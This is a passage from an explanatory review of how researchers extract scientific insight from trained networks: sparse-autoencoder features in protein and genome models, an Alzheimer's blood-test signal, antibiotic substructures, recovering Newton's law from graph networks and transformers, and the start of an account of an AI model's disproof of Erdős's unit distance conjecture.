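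The timing strongly suggests that the programs caused the change, but the study had no comparison group of professionals without access to them. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether trying new moves made players better or whether better players became more willing to try them. The Go players had far more time with their programs than the four grandmasters had with AlphaZero's puzzles, and they learned without anyone extracting concept vectors. But the quality scores do not show which ideas they learned, and Shin and colleagues leave to future research how the new moves differ in style from those players invented before 2016.

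## Biology read out of protein and genome models

Go professionals could learn from their programs' moves, but protein and genome models mostly produce predictions, and biologists can learn little from a prediction about the reasons behind it. Some of these models predict very well, so researchers hope that they encode biology nobody has described yet. Here the artefact is the trained model itself, and recovering a theory means working out what the model has learned, as in microscope AI.

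### How the models learn

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. To train a protein language model, researchers typically hide some letters and have the model predict them from the rest. The model assigns each possible amino acid a probability, and the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct one. The penalty is 3.0 if the model gives all 20 the same probability, and 0.69 if it gives the correct one a probability of one half. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

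A protein language model receives no information about what proteins do, so it can improve only by picking up regularities in natural sequences. For example, if two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often survives evolution only alongside a matching change in the other. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that these models mainly store such patterns rather than the physics of proteins. The biology people extract from them may therefore resemble a catalogue of recurring parts more than a theory of folding.

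A genome language model learns from DNA, usually by predicting the next letter. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion letters from all domains of life. They changed single letters in natural genomes and measured how much this lowered the probability the model assigned to the sequence. The probability dropped sharply for changes to the three letters that start a gene. Within genes, the size of the drop followed a repeating three-letter pattern, matching how cells read DNA in triplets.

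Evo 2 distinguished between genetic codes. In most organisms the triplets TAA, TAG and TGA all mark the end of a protein, but in single-celled organisms called ciliates only TGA does. Evo 2 rated misplaced end markers by the organism's own code, though for ciliates it needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of surrounding DNA.

### Splitting activations into features

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so such knowledge is hard to find by checking what each unit responds to. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more ideas than it has units by giving each idea its own direction in the activations. In chess, Schut and colleagues looked for such directions by comparing good and bad lines of play. A sparse autoencoder searches for thousands of directions at once, without comparisons or labels.

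Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard equations:

z = σ(W<sub>enc</sub>h + b<sub>enc</sub>)

ĥ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>dec</sub>

𝓛 = ‖h − ĥ‖<sup>2</sup> + αR(z)

Here h is the list of activations from the model, and z is a longer list with one number per feature. The function σ makes many of those numbers zero and none negative. The second equation rebuilds the activations as ĥ by multiplying each feature's direction, a column of W<sub>dec</sub>, by its number in z and adding the results. The loss 𝓛 combines the rebuilding error with a penalty R(z) for using features, weighted by the constant α. In the original version, R(z) is the sum of the numbers in z. Newer versions called TopK instead keep a fixed number of the largest values in z and set the rest to zero.

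Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The model produces the activations (1.2, 1.6), and α is 0.1. The autoencoder could rebuild them in either of these ways:

| Features used | Rebuilding error | Sum of z | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × A and 1.6 × B | 0 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| 2 × C | 0 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

Both are exact, but training favours the one with a single feature because its loss is lower. If C stands for a zinc-binding site, the autoencoder now represents it with one number, whereas each of the model's own units also responds to something else.

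The method assumes that a description with few features is closer to how the model works. The loss doesn't refer to biology, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each feature means, if anything.

### InterPLM's features and the missing labels

Simon and Zou applied this method to a small version of ESM-2, a protein language model with six layers of 320 units each. They trained sparse autoencoders with 10,240 features per layer on five million protein sequences. To interpret the features, they used Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts label parts of proteins, such as binding sites and structural domains. They took 50,000 proteins and 433 kinds of label, which they called concepts, and scored how well each feature's activity predicted each concept:

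F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of amino acids with the label among those that activate the feature. Recall would normally be the share of labelled amino acids that activate the feature, but some features are much more specific than the labels. One activates on two positions in a type of domain hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was 1, but its ordinary recall was 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature activated anywhere inside it, which raised that feature's recall to 1.

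A feature or unit matched a concept if its F1 exceeded 0.5 in both halves of the data. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched at least one concept, covering 143 concepts in total. At most 46 of the model's own units per layer matched, covering 15 concepts.

The first comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the autoencoder had 32 times as many features as the layer had units. The counts amount to about 25% of features and 14% of units. The rise from 15 concepts to 143 is better evidence that the autoencoder made more of what the model had learned readable. The threshold is also lenient, since a feature that detects every domain can pass even if almost two-thirds of the amino acids that activate it lack the label.

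Simon and Zou also shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained autoencoders on the shuffled model. The autoencoders produced hundreds of features for individual amino acids but none that matched the more complex biological concepts. This control shows that the complex features depend on what ESM-2 learned, and that an autoencoder can find nameable features even in a model that has learned nothing.

Swiss-Prot labels accounted for less than 20% of the features across the layers. For each of 1,200 sampled features, Simon and Zou asked the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a description from examples and then use it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. Claude also saw database information about the proteins, so the descriptions probably work best for features that existing vocabulary can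 express.

Some apparent mistakes turned out to be gaps in the database. One feature activates on a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label, and another database, InterPro, already listed a Nudix motif in the remaining protein. A second feature led the researchers to a missing label for a domain found in protein-cutting enzymes, which InterPro also already included.

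A third proposal concerned a feature that activates around the places where certain bacterial enzymes, which attach sugars to other molecules, bind a sugar compound and magnesium. In one protein, these binding sites were labelled right next to the activated positions. Simon and Zou suggested that the same positions mark binding sites in related proteins without such labels, but nobody had tested this in the laboratory when they published.

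Researchers tested what some features do inside a protein model. Collagen, the main protein in connective tissue, has the amino acid glycine at every third position. When they raised the activity of a feature for this pattern at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three places later. The feature therefore affects the model's predictions, but the pattern in collagen was already well known.

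### Known elements in Evo 2

Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting neural networks, worked with the Arc Institute on Evo 2. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes training sparse autoencoders on the model's 26th layer and comparing the features with known biological concepts. Some matched the boundaries between exons and introns (the parts of a gene that cells keep and those they cut out), binding sites for proteins that switch genes on or off, and elements of protein structure. Others matched prophages, viral genomes inserted into bacterial ones. ScienceBlog reports a feature that activates specifically on spacers, fragments of viral DNA that bacteria keep from past infections.

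These are impressive matches for a model trained on unlabelled DNA. Brixi and colleagues suggest using the features to find prophages that biologists have missed, which would provide new examples of a known element. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the journal version, describes the features a little more cautiously, as representations "associated with biological features".

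The published descriptions contain much less about features with no known counterpart. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a website for exploring features in 100 bacterial genomes, displays those that correspond to known genomic concepts and ranks them by F1 score. This is a sensible way to check the method, but a feature representing a new kind of genetic element would have no label to be scored against. Simon and Zou introduced a similar bias by training 20 autoencoders per layer and keeping the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot.

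Some known elements are also harder to find than others. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compared Evo 2's raw activations with the features obtained by splitting them, using 55 tests based on human genome annotations. The features were more interpretable in 42 tests but not in the other 13.

A feature may also be missing because of the training data. Brixi and colleagues deliberately left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of Evo 2's training data. The model predicted those genomes poorly, and its ratings did not correlate with the measured fitness of proteins from human viruses. Biologists therefore can't conclude that a pattern is unimportant just because Evo 2 has no feature for it.

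### Fragment length in a blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In 2026, Goodfire and another company, Prima Mente, tried to extract something biologists did not already know. Prima Mente had trained a seven-billion-parameter model called Pleiades on human DNA, including fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The training data also included the positions of methyl groups, chemical tags that help control genes. Prima Mente then built a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on Pleiades, using blood samples from 81 people in Oxford, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

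In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, probes of the kind used on AlphaZero showed that Pleiades encoded both the methylation and the length of each fragment. The probes did not show which one the classifier relied on, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

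They then built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. They calculated seven statistics, such as the average length and the share of short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people and kept the 11 measurements that proved useful in at least 90% of the samples. Many of these involved fragments shorter than the DNA wrapped around a nucleosome, the protein spool on which cells store DNA.

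The researchers tested this classifier on 25 people from a separate study, who differed from the first group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
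| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but Goodfire's main claim, that it generalises better than earlier kinds of biomarker, is less well supported. The intervals overlap widely, and different results from a few people could change the ranking. The company acknowledges that the samples are small and says that validation in larger groups is under way.

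The classifier also scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, which Goodfire takes as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. The score might equally mean that the classifier fails on samples collected differently. A dataset of patients with each disease, all sampled the same way, would settle this.

The results also don't show why fragment length predicts the disease. It might reflect damage to brain or immune cells, or how people handled the samples. When blood stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. If patients' samples had waited longer than those of healthy volunteers, a classifier could learn to detect the delay rather than the disease. Goodfire mentions the general problem of confounders and says only experiments can establish a mechanism.

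The researchers extracted a simple idea, that fragment length is a possible sign of Alzheimer's, and used it to build a classifier that doesn't need Pleiades. But doctors already study fragment length as a sign of cancer, so someone might have tried it for Alzheimer's anyway. Goodfire describes the contribution modestly, calling interpretability a tool for "hypothesis triage", meaning that it helps researchers decide which of many possible signals to test first.

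### Antibiotic substructures tested in the laboratory

Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues had already tested a neural network's prediction in animals, in a study published in *Nature* in 2024. They measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and whether the compounds harmed human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds.

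Wong and colleagues took compounds with high scores and used Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does, to look for a small part of each molecule that would still score highly by itself. They did not look inside the networks for features. The search produced chemical substructures, which chemists can draw, look up and search for in other molecules.

The researchers then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Active compounds were more common in the groups that shared a predicted substructure. One group worked against bacteria resistant to the antibiotics methicillin and vancomycin, and reduced infections in mice. The networks only predicted whether a compound would work, so the researchers ran further experiments to learn how. The results suggested that this group disrupts the electrochemical gradient across bacterial membranes.

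This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the Alzheimer's signal. Chemists could use the proposed principle to choose new compounds and test whether they killed bacteria, whereas the blood test could show only that fragment length was correlated with diagnosis. It also helped that the explanation used terms chemists already use. A sparse autoencoder might find a feature that biologists have no term for, and someone then has to work out what it is.

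Later work has moved towards designing antibiotics from scratch. In *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026) review generative models that propose new molecules with a desired combination of safety and behaviour in the body, a form of inverse design, and caution researchers to apply deep learning judiciously. About 90% of candidates in traditional drug development fail before or during phase 1 trials, so Wong's compounds may never become medicines even if the principle behind them is right.

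### How often features reappear

Before biologists spend months testing a feature, they need to know whether it would appear again if someone retrained the autoencoder. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed can lead to a different result. The best evidence on this comes from language models trained on text.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed and paired each feature in one with its closest counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if its direction and its counterpart's had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Only 30% of features were shared for an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for a smaller autoencoder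 trained on a smaller model. When they trained nine copies of the smaller autoencoder, about 35% of the features in any copy appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, such as one that activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A feature with a clear meaning may therefore not reappear in another autoencoder, and a single autoencoder will miss some meaningful features.

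Gerasimov and colleagues found more stability with 96 autoencoders of 16,384 features each, trained on GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features activated less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Removing them worsened the model's predictions only slightly. The two studies used different models, sizes and matching rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller autoencoders.

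As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every run, so they were not just noise. But each run divided the region differently, as two maps of one town might have grids at different angles. In such cases, researchers might do better to interpret the whole region than any one feature in it.

More training data helps make features reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). In one set-up, 2% of the features closely matched those from the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The autoencoders could already reconstruct the model's activations well at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are reproducible.

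These results suggest that InterPLM's features may be fairly stable. Simon and Zou used a modest number of features, about a billion training examples, and the original type of penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found produces more stable features than TopK. Goodfire used a variant of TopK for both Evo 2 and Pleiades. But proteins and DNA differ from text, and only retraining on the biological models can show how stable their features are.

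Keeping only stable features could also discard unnoticed biological patterns, because these may well be rare, and rare features are less likely to reappear.

### Telling a discovery from an artefact of the method

A feature that matches a known label gives biologists confidence in the tool but tells them nothing new. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat the features of protein models as a source of hypotheses, which is the right status for an unlabelled one. Success with labelled features doesn't make an unlabelled one any more likely to be a discovery, because the labelled ones passed a test that it could not take. Each possible explanation needs a different test:

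| Explanation | Test | Result in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| The autoencoder created the feature | Retrain with new seeds, and on a model with shuffled weights | The feature disappears, or also appears in the shuffled model |
| The training data are biased | Use data in which the suspected cause and the biology vary separately | The feature follows the suspected cause |
| The feature marks unknown biology | Alter the element in a molecule or cell | Its function changes more than in a matched control |

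The first two tests need only computers and suitable data. Researchers could quickly run them on the binding sites Simon and Zou proposed, starting with the other 19 autoencoders the pair trained for the same layer. For the Alzheimer's signal, researchers could adjust the data so that patients and healthy people had the same distribution of fragment lengths, then check whether the original classifier failed. This would show whether the classifier depends on length, but not why patients' fragments differ. Chang and colleagues used the same method for mass in particle physics.

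Only the third test can establish a new biological fact. For the binding sites, biologists would replace the amino acids that the feature picks out and measure whether the enzyme still binds its sugar compound. As a control, they would also need to replace other amino acids that evolution has preserved equally well, because damaging almost any well-preserved part of an enzyme can stop it working, and a model trained on natural sequences is bound to detect such parts. If binding weakened only when they replaced the predicted amino acids, and the same happened in several related enzymes without labels, the feature would have helped them find binding sites that the database did not contain.

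## The law of gravity as a test of recovery from trained networks

Biologists who look for a new theory inside a protein model don't know what it would look like, or whether the model contains one. Planetary motion makes an easier test, because physicists already know the right answer. Researchers can train a network on the movements of planets, try to extract a theory from it, and compare the result with Newton's law of gravity:

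F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r<sup>2</sup>

Here F is the force between two bodies, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Astronomers could predict orbits before they knew the law of gravity. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained these ellipses with a law that also applies to moons and falling objects. Researchers have extracted Newton's law from one kind of network, but they got only nonsensical formulas from another that predicted orbits almost perfectly.

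### Searching for a short formula

Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, such as the outputs of a trained network. One common method, described by Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) in *Explainable AI*, breeds formulas from simple operations such as addition and multiplication, much as Thompson's program bred circuits. Another builds the formula from as few terms as possible, chosen from a list of candidates.

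Adding terms to a formula usually makes it fit better, even if the extra terms only reproduce errors in the data, so the program has to weigh accuracy against length. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, sorted the candidates by complexity and chose the one with the highest score:

score = −Δ ln(error) / Δ complexity

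The fraction divides the drop in the logarithm of the average error by the increase in complexity, both measured against the next simpler candidate.

Suppose someone measures a force of 16.1 at distance 1, 3.9 at distance 2 and 1.1 at distance 4. Each number, variable and operation counts as one unit of complexity, and r<sup>2</sup> counts as r × r.

| Formula | Complexity | Average error | Score |
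|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.03 | – |
| 16/r | 3 | 2.37 | 0.38 |
| 16/r<sup>2</sup> | 5 | 0.10 | 1.58 |
| 16/r<sup>2</sup> + 0.1 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The last formula is the most accurate, but its extra term improves the fit only slightly, so the program chooses 16/r<sup>2</sup>. The program would choose a formula even if the data followed no simple law.

The search becomes impractical when a law has many parts. If a law has two parts with a billion candidate formulas each, there are 10<sup>18</sup> combinations. Cranmer and colleagues avoided this by first training a network with a separate component for each part. They could then search for each part's formula separately, which in this example means two billion candidates.

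### Networks that pass forces between bodies

The trained network was a graph network, which represents bodies as vertices and connects them with edges. For each pair of bodies, one component computes a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach a body, and another component converts the total into the body's acceleration. The network therefore uses messages in place of forces, but they need not equal the real forces.

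Cranmer and colleagues trained such networks on simulations of four or eight particles, then used R<sup>2</sup> to measure how well the real forces accounted for the messages. R<sup>2</sup> is 1 for a perfect fit and about 0 for no relationship. For an inverse-square force in two dimensions, R<sup>2</sup> was 0.004 when each message had 100 numbers. It rose to 0.993 when they allowed only two numbers, and to 0.990 when they kept all 100 but penalised large ones. But compact messages did not always match the forces. For electric charges in two dimensions, R<sup>2</sup> was 0.004 with the penalty and 0.947 with the two-number limit.

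Even the successful messages did not match the textbook description exactly. One extracted formula was

(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) m<sub>2</sub> / r<sup>3</sup>

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the bodies along two axes. Dividing Δx by r<sup>3</sup> gives the x-component of an inverse-square force, so this formula mixes two components of the force. The rest of the network can undo the mixing, so training has no reason to prefer the unmixed version. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) reports a similar result for another network trained on gravity, which represented the system by combinations of distance and velocity instead of each separately. These are problems of identifiability, which concerns whether the evidence singles out one explanation or fits several.

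Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the method to real data in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They used NASA's records of the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained a graph network on the first 30 years and tested it on the last three. The network also had to learn one number for each body, corresponding to its mass, and divided the total message by this number to get the body's acceleration.

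The network predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2%, but the errors accumulated, and its simulated orbits drifted after several months. Symbolic regression then tested more than 100 million formulas against 500 outputs of the component that computed the messages, and Newton's law of gravity scored best.

Lemos and colleagues replaced the network component with this formula and estimated the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from 9.1% with the network to 1.6% with the formula, and the simulated orbits became as accurate as those calculated from Newton's law with the true masses.

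The remaining errors were mostly in the masses of bodies that hardly affect the others. A planet's mass increases the force on it and its resistance to that force equally, so its own orbit depends very little on its mass. Astronomers have to infer the mass from the planet's pull on other bodies. Venus, for instance, has no moons, so its mass is hard to estimate accurately from these data.

### What the researchers built in

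Lemos and colleagues built much of classical mechanics into the graph network. It added up the forces between pairs of bodies and divided the total by a mass, following Newton's second law, and it kept the two forces between any pair equal and opposite, following his third. The network received only relative positions, so the location of the whole system could not affect its predictions, and random rotations of the data trained it to ignore the system's orientation. Logarithms and spherical coordinates helped it handle the huge range of distances.

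The network therefore had to learn only the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have found the law without this prior knowledge. The complaint that Krenn and colleagues made about programs that rediscover known laws can also be made about this result, because Lemos and colleagues knew which assumptions would help.

Cranmer and colleagues had already tried the method on a problem without a known answer. They used a simulation of the universe containing 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos, and trained a graph network to predict how much denser each halo's surroundings were than average. The formula extracted from the network adds up the masses of nearby halos, giving less weight to those farther away. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand, but it had seven adjustable constants,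 while the hand-designed formula had three.

A harder test showed that the extra constants were not just fitting noise. When the researchers trained a new network without the densest 20% of cases, symbolic regression produced a formula of the same form. On the excluded cases, the network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. Cranmer and colleagues now had a better rule for predicting density, but they left a detailed explanation of it to later work.

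### A transformer that predicted orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a network with no mechanics built in. It was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. They trained it to predict the next position in a sequence, using 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. It received positions as tokens, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins.

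The transformer's predictions had an R<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets had not moved.

Vafa and colleagues then tested the transformer's inductive bias, meaning the kind of pattern it tends to extend when it has little data. In Newtonian mechanics, the positions, velocities and masses at one moment, together called the state, determine what happens next. The researchers invented 100 quantities that depended only on the state and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of the transformer on 100 examples of each. If the transformer represented orbits by their Newtonian states, its copies should have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, they often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

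The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions for the solar system were poor, even though they gave it 1% of the true forces. For a larger set of simulated systems, they ran symbolic regression on five samples of its predictions and got five different formulas:

| Sample | Extracted formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m<sub>2</sub>) |
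| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m<sub>1</sub>)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m<sub>1</sub>) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e<sup>m<sub>2</sub></sup>)) |

Three of these formulas do not include distance. As a control, the researchers made predictions with a simple method that looked up the most similar known states. Symbolic regression on those predictions recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

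Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression always returns a formula. The results are therefore better evidence that no short formula described the network's predictions than that the network had learned five laws.

Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did mostly poorly in a small test. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that these ten values were forces. Their training text covers Newton's law, but they did not reliably apply it to unlabelled numbers.

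### Why the two results differ

The most important difference is probably the architecture. The graph network had a component that computed an interaction for each pair of bodies, and Newton's second law determined how the network used the result. The transformer could predict positions by any method that worked. Vafa and colleagues attribute the success of Lemos and colleagues to the laws of motion built into the graph network.

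The training data also differed. Lemos and colleagues trained their network to predict accelerations, which are forces divided by masses, whereas the transformer predicted positions rounded to bins about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from Earth to the sun). In a week, gravity pulls Earth only about half that bin width away from the straight line it would otherwise follow, and the effect on Neptune is about 900 times smaller. Two or three neighbouring positions were therefore too imprecise to determine most forces. Half of the transformer's training sequences had six-month steps, in which Earth travels halfway around the sun.

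Another difficulty was that the planets' positions contained little information about their masses, because the simulations left out the pull of planets on one another. The control method received the masses directly, which gave it an unfair advantage. But the missing information cannot explain the whole failure. In the solar-system test, the researchers rescaled the forces so that a planet's mass did not matter. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal the masses, and symbolic regression still gave a wrong formula, m<sub>1</sub>/e<sup>r</sup>.

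Lemos and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the output of a component designed to act as a force, while Vafa and colleagues applied it to the transformer's final predictions after fine-tuning. A transformer might contain information about forces that its predictions don't reflect after a small amount of fine-tuning.

### Changing what the transformer sees

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), the main reply to Vafa and colleagues, argues that small changes can make a transformer compute forces. It first examines how the original transformer represented the 7,000 bins. The transformer started with no information about which bins were adjacent and had to learn this from the data. A probe could recover the coordinates only roughly (R<sup>2</sup> = 0.86), and a circular orbit became four blurred clusters. A network must represent distance accurately to calculate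 a force that depends on it.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave new transformers exact coordinates instead of bins, and added noise during training so that small errors would not send the simulated planets off course. They then varied how many past positions the network could use:

| Past positions available | R<sup>2</sup> for forces | R<sup>2</sup> for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
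| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The transformer represented forces, as in Newton's theory, when it was given only two positions, and the dimensions of the ellipse, as in Kepler's, when it was given 100. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favour it.

The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)<sup>2</sup>

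A network that receives only the current and previous positions must compute the last term to predict accurately. Every orbit in these simulations had the same central mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. By restricting the network to two positions, Liu and colleagues built in the fact that Newton's equation needs no earlier positions. This assumption is much weaker than those in the graph network.

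They also used probes, so they had to know in advance to look for forces, and they did not extract a formula. They suggest adding symbolic regression to search the network's internals for laws automatically.

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the bins but trained a transformer to predict angular momentum, which stays constant during an orbit, as well as positions. This improved its forecasts of orbits, but the study also found that predicting a physical quantity better does not automatically make long forecasts more reliable. The researchers supplied the correct angular momentum during training, so this method teaches a network known physics rather than recovering a law from it. Neither follow-up study extracted Newton's formula from a general-purpose transformer.

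### Prediction without an underlying law

A network can predict well without representing everything that determines the outcome. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on game records to predict moves in the board game Othello, and almost all of the networks' top choices were legal. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, which was all its training required.

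A network can score poorly on the inductive-bias test and still have learned something useful. Training a transformer on game records did not improve its scores on that test, but it raised its accuracy at a new task, judging which player had more pieces, from 75% to 96%.

Other networks trained on physical systems represent physics in different ways. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes earlier work on models trained on physical simulations, in which changing the activations along one direction could create or suppress a feature such as vorticity, the local spinning of a fluid. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) finds that video models spread information about motion across many dimensions, and concludes that compact variables are "not guaranteed".

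An accurate network may contain a general law, a description that works only for familiar cases, or many special-purpose rules. Tests on ordinary orbits could not distinguish Kepler's ellipses from Newton's law, but only Newton's law would still apply to a planet that passed close to a second star. Tools such as sparse autoencoders can help researchers read what a network has learned, but if they find no compact theory in an accurate network, the network may not contain one.

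## The unit distance counterexample and how mathematicians digested it

Unlike a trained network's predictions, a mathematical proof comes with reasons. But trained readers can check every step without seeing why the proof works or what else its ideas could prove. Mathematicians gain this understanding through digestion, which means simplifying a correct proof, relating it to known work and extracting methods they can reuse. In May 2026, nine mathematicians did this for an OpenAI model's proof that answered an 80-year-old question in geometry.

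### Erdős's question

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Shrinking the grid so that a suitable longer distance between points becomes one unit gives more pairs.

In a 5 × 5 grid, for example, 40 pairs of points are next to each other, at distance 1. A knight's move, two steps one way and one step to the side, has length √5. These moves have four possible directions, if opposite directions count as one, and each fits into the grid in 4 × 3 = 12 places, so 48 pairs of points are a knight's move apart. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 makes those distances equal to 1, so the 25 points now have 48 unit distances instead of 40.

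Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing explicit unit-distance lower-bound certificates*, does this calculation for a 23 × 23 grid and gets 1,848 pairs at distance √5. The same method gives the other rows of this table:

| Squared distance | Directions | Pairs in a 23 × 23 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,012 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,848 |
| 65 = 5 × 13 | 8 | 2,536 |

The useful squared distances are products of primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. Each extra prime doubles the number of directions but also multiplies the squared distance, so the grid must be larger. Including 17 would give 16 directions at a distance of about 33, which is longer than this grid's diagonal.

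By using more primes as the grid grew, Erdős found sets of *n* points with at least

n<sup>1 + c/log log n</sup>

unit distances, for some constant *c* greater than 0. Since log log *n* grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent gradually falls to 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do better, apart from the value of *c*. He sometimes stated a weaker version, written n<sup>1+o(1)</sup>, in which the exponent still has to fall to 1 but may do so more slowly. The best proven upper limit, a constant times n<sup>4/3</sup>, dates from 1984.

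Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks most people who worked on this one tried to prove the conjecture.

### The model's disproof

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems and described it as a general-purpose reasoning system, not one trained specifically for mathematics. The model proved that, for some fixed δ greater than 0, *n* points can have at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> unit distances for infinitely many values of *n*. This refutes both versions of the conjecture because the exponent stays a fixed amount above 1.

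OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* reproduces the prompt and the model's original answer. The prompt, also written by AI, required a complete proof or disproof and ruled out partial progress. An automated grader rated the answer as very likely correct before any person examined it carefully. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) credits Lijie Chen of OpenAI with using the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney with verifying the result.

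### Fixed primes in a growing number system

To see how the model extended Erdős's idea, it helps to treat the grid points as Gaussian integers. These are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The squared length of *a* + *bi* is a<sup>2</sup> + b<sup>2</sup>, which equals (a + bi)(a − bi), and *a* − *bi* is its conjugate. Some ordinary primes have factors in this system:

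5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)

13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

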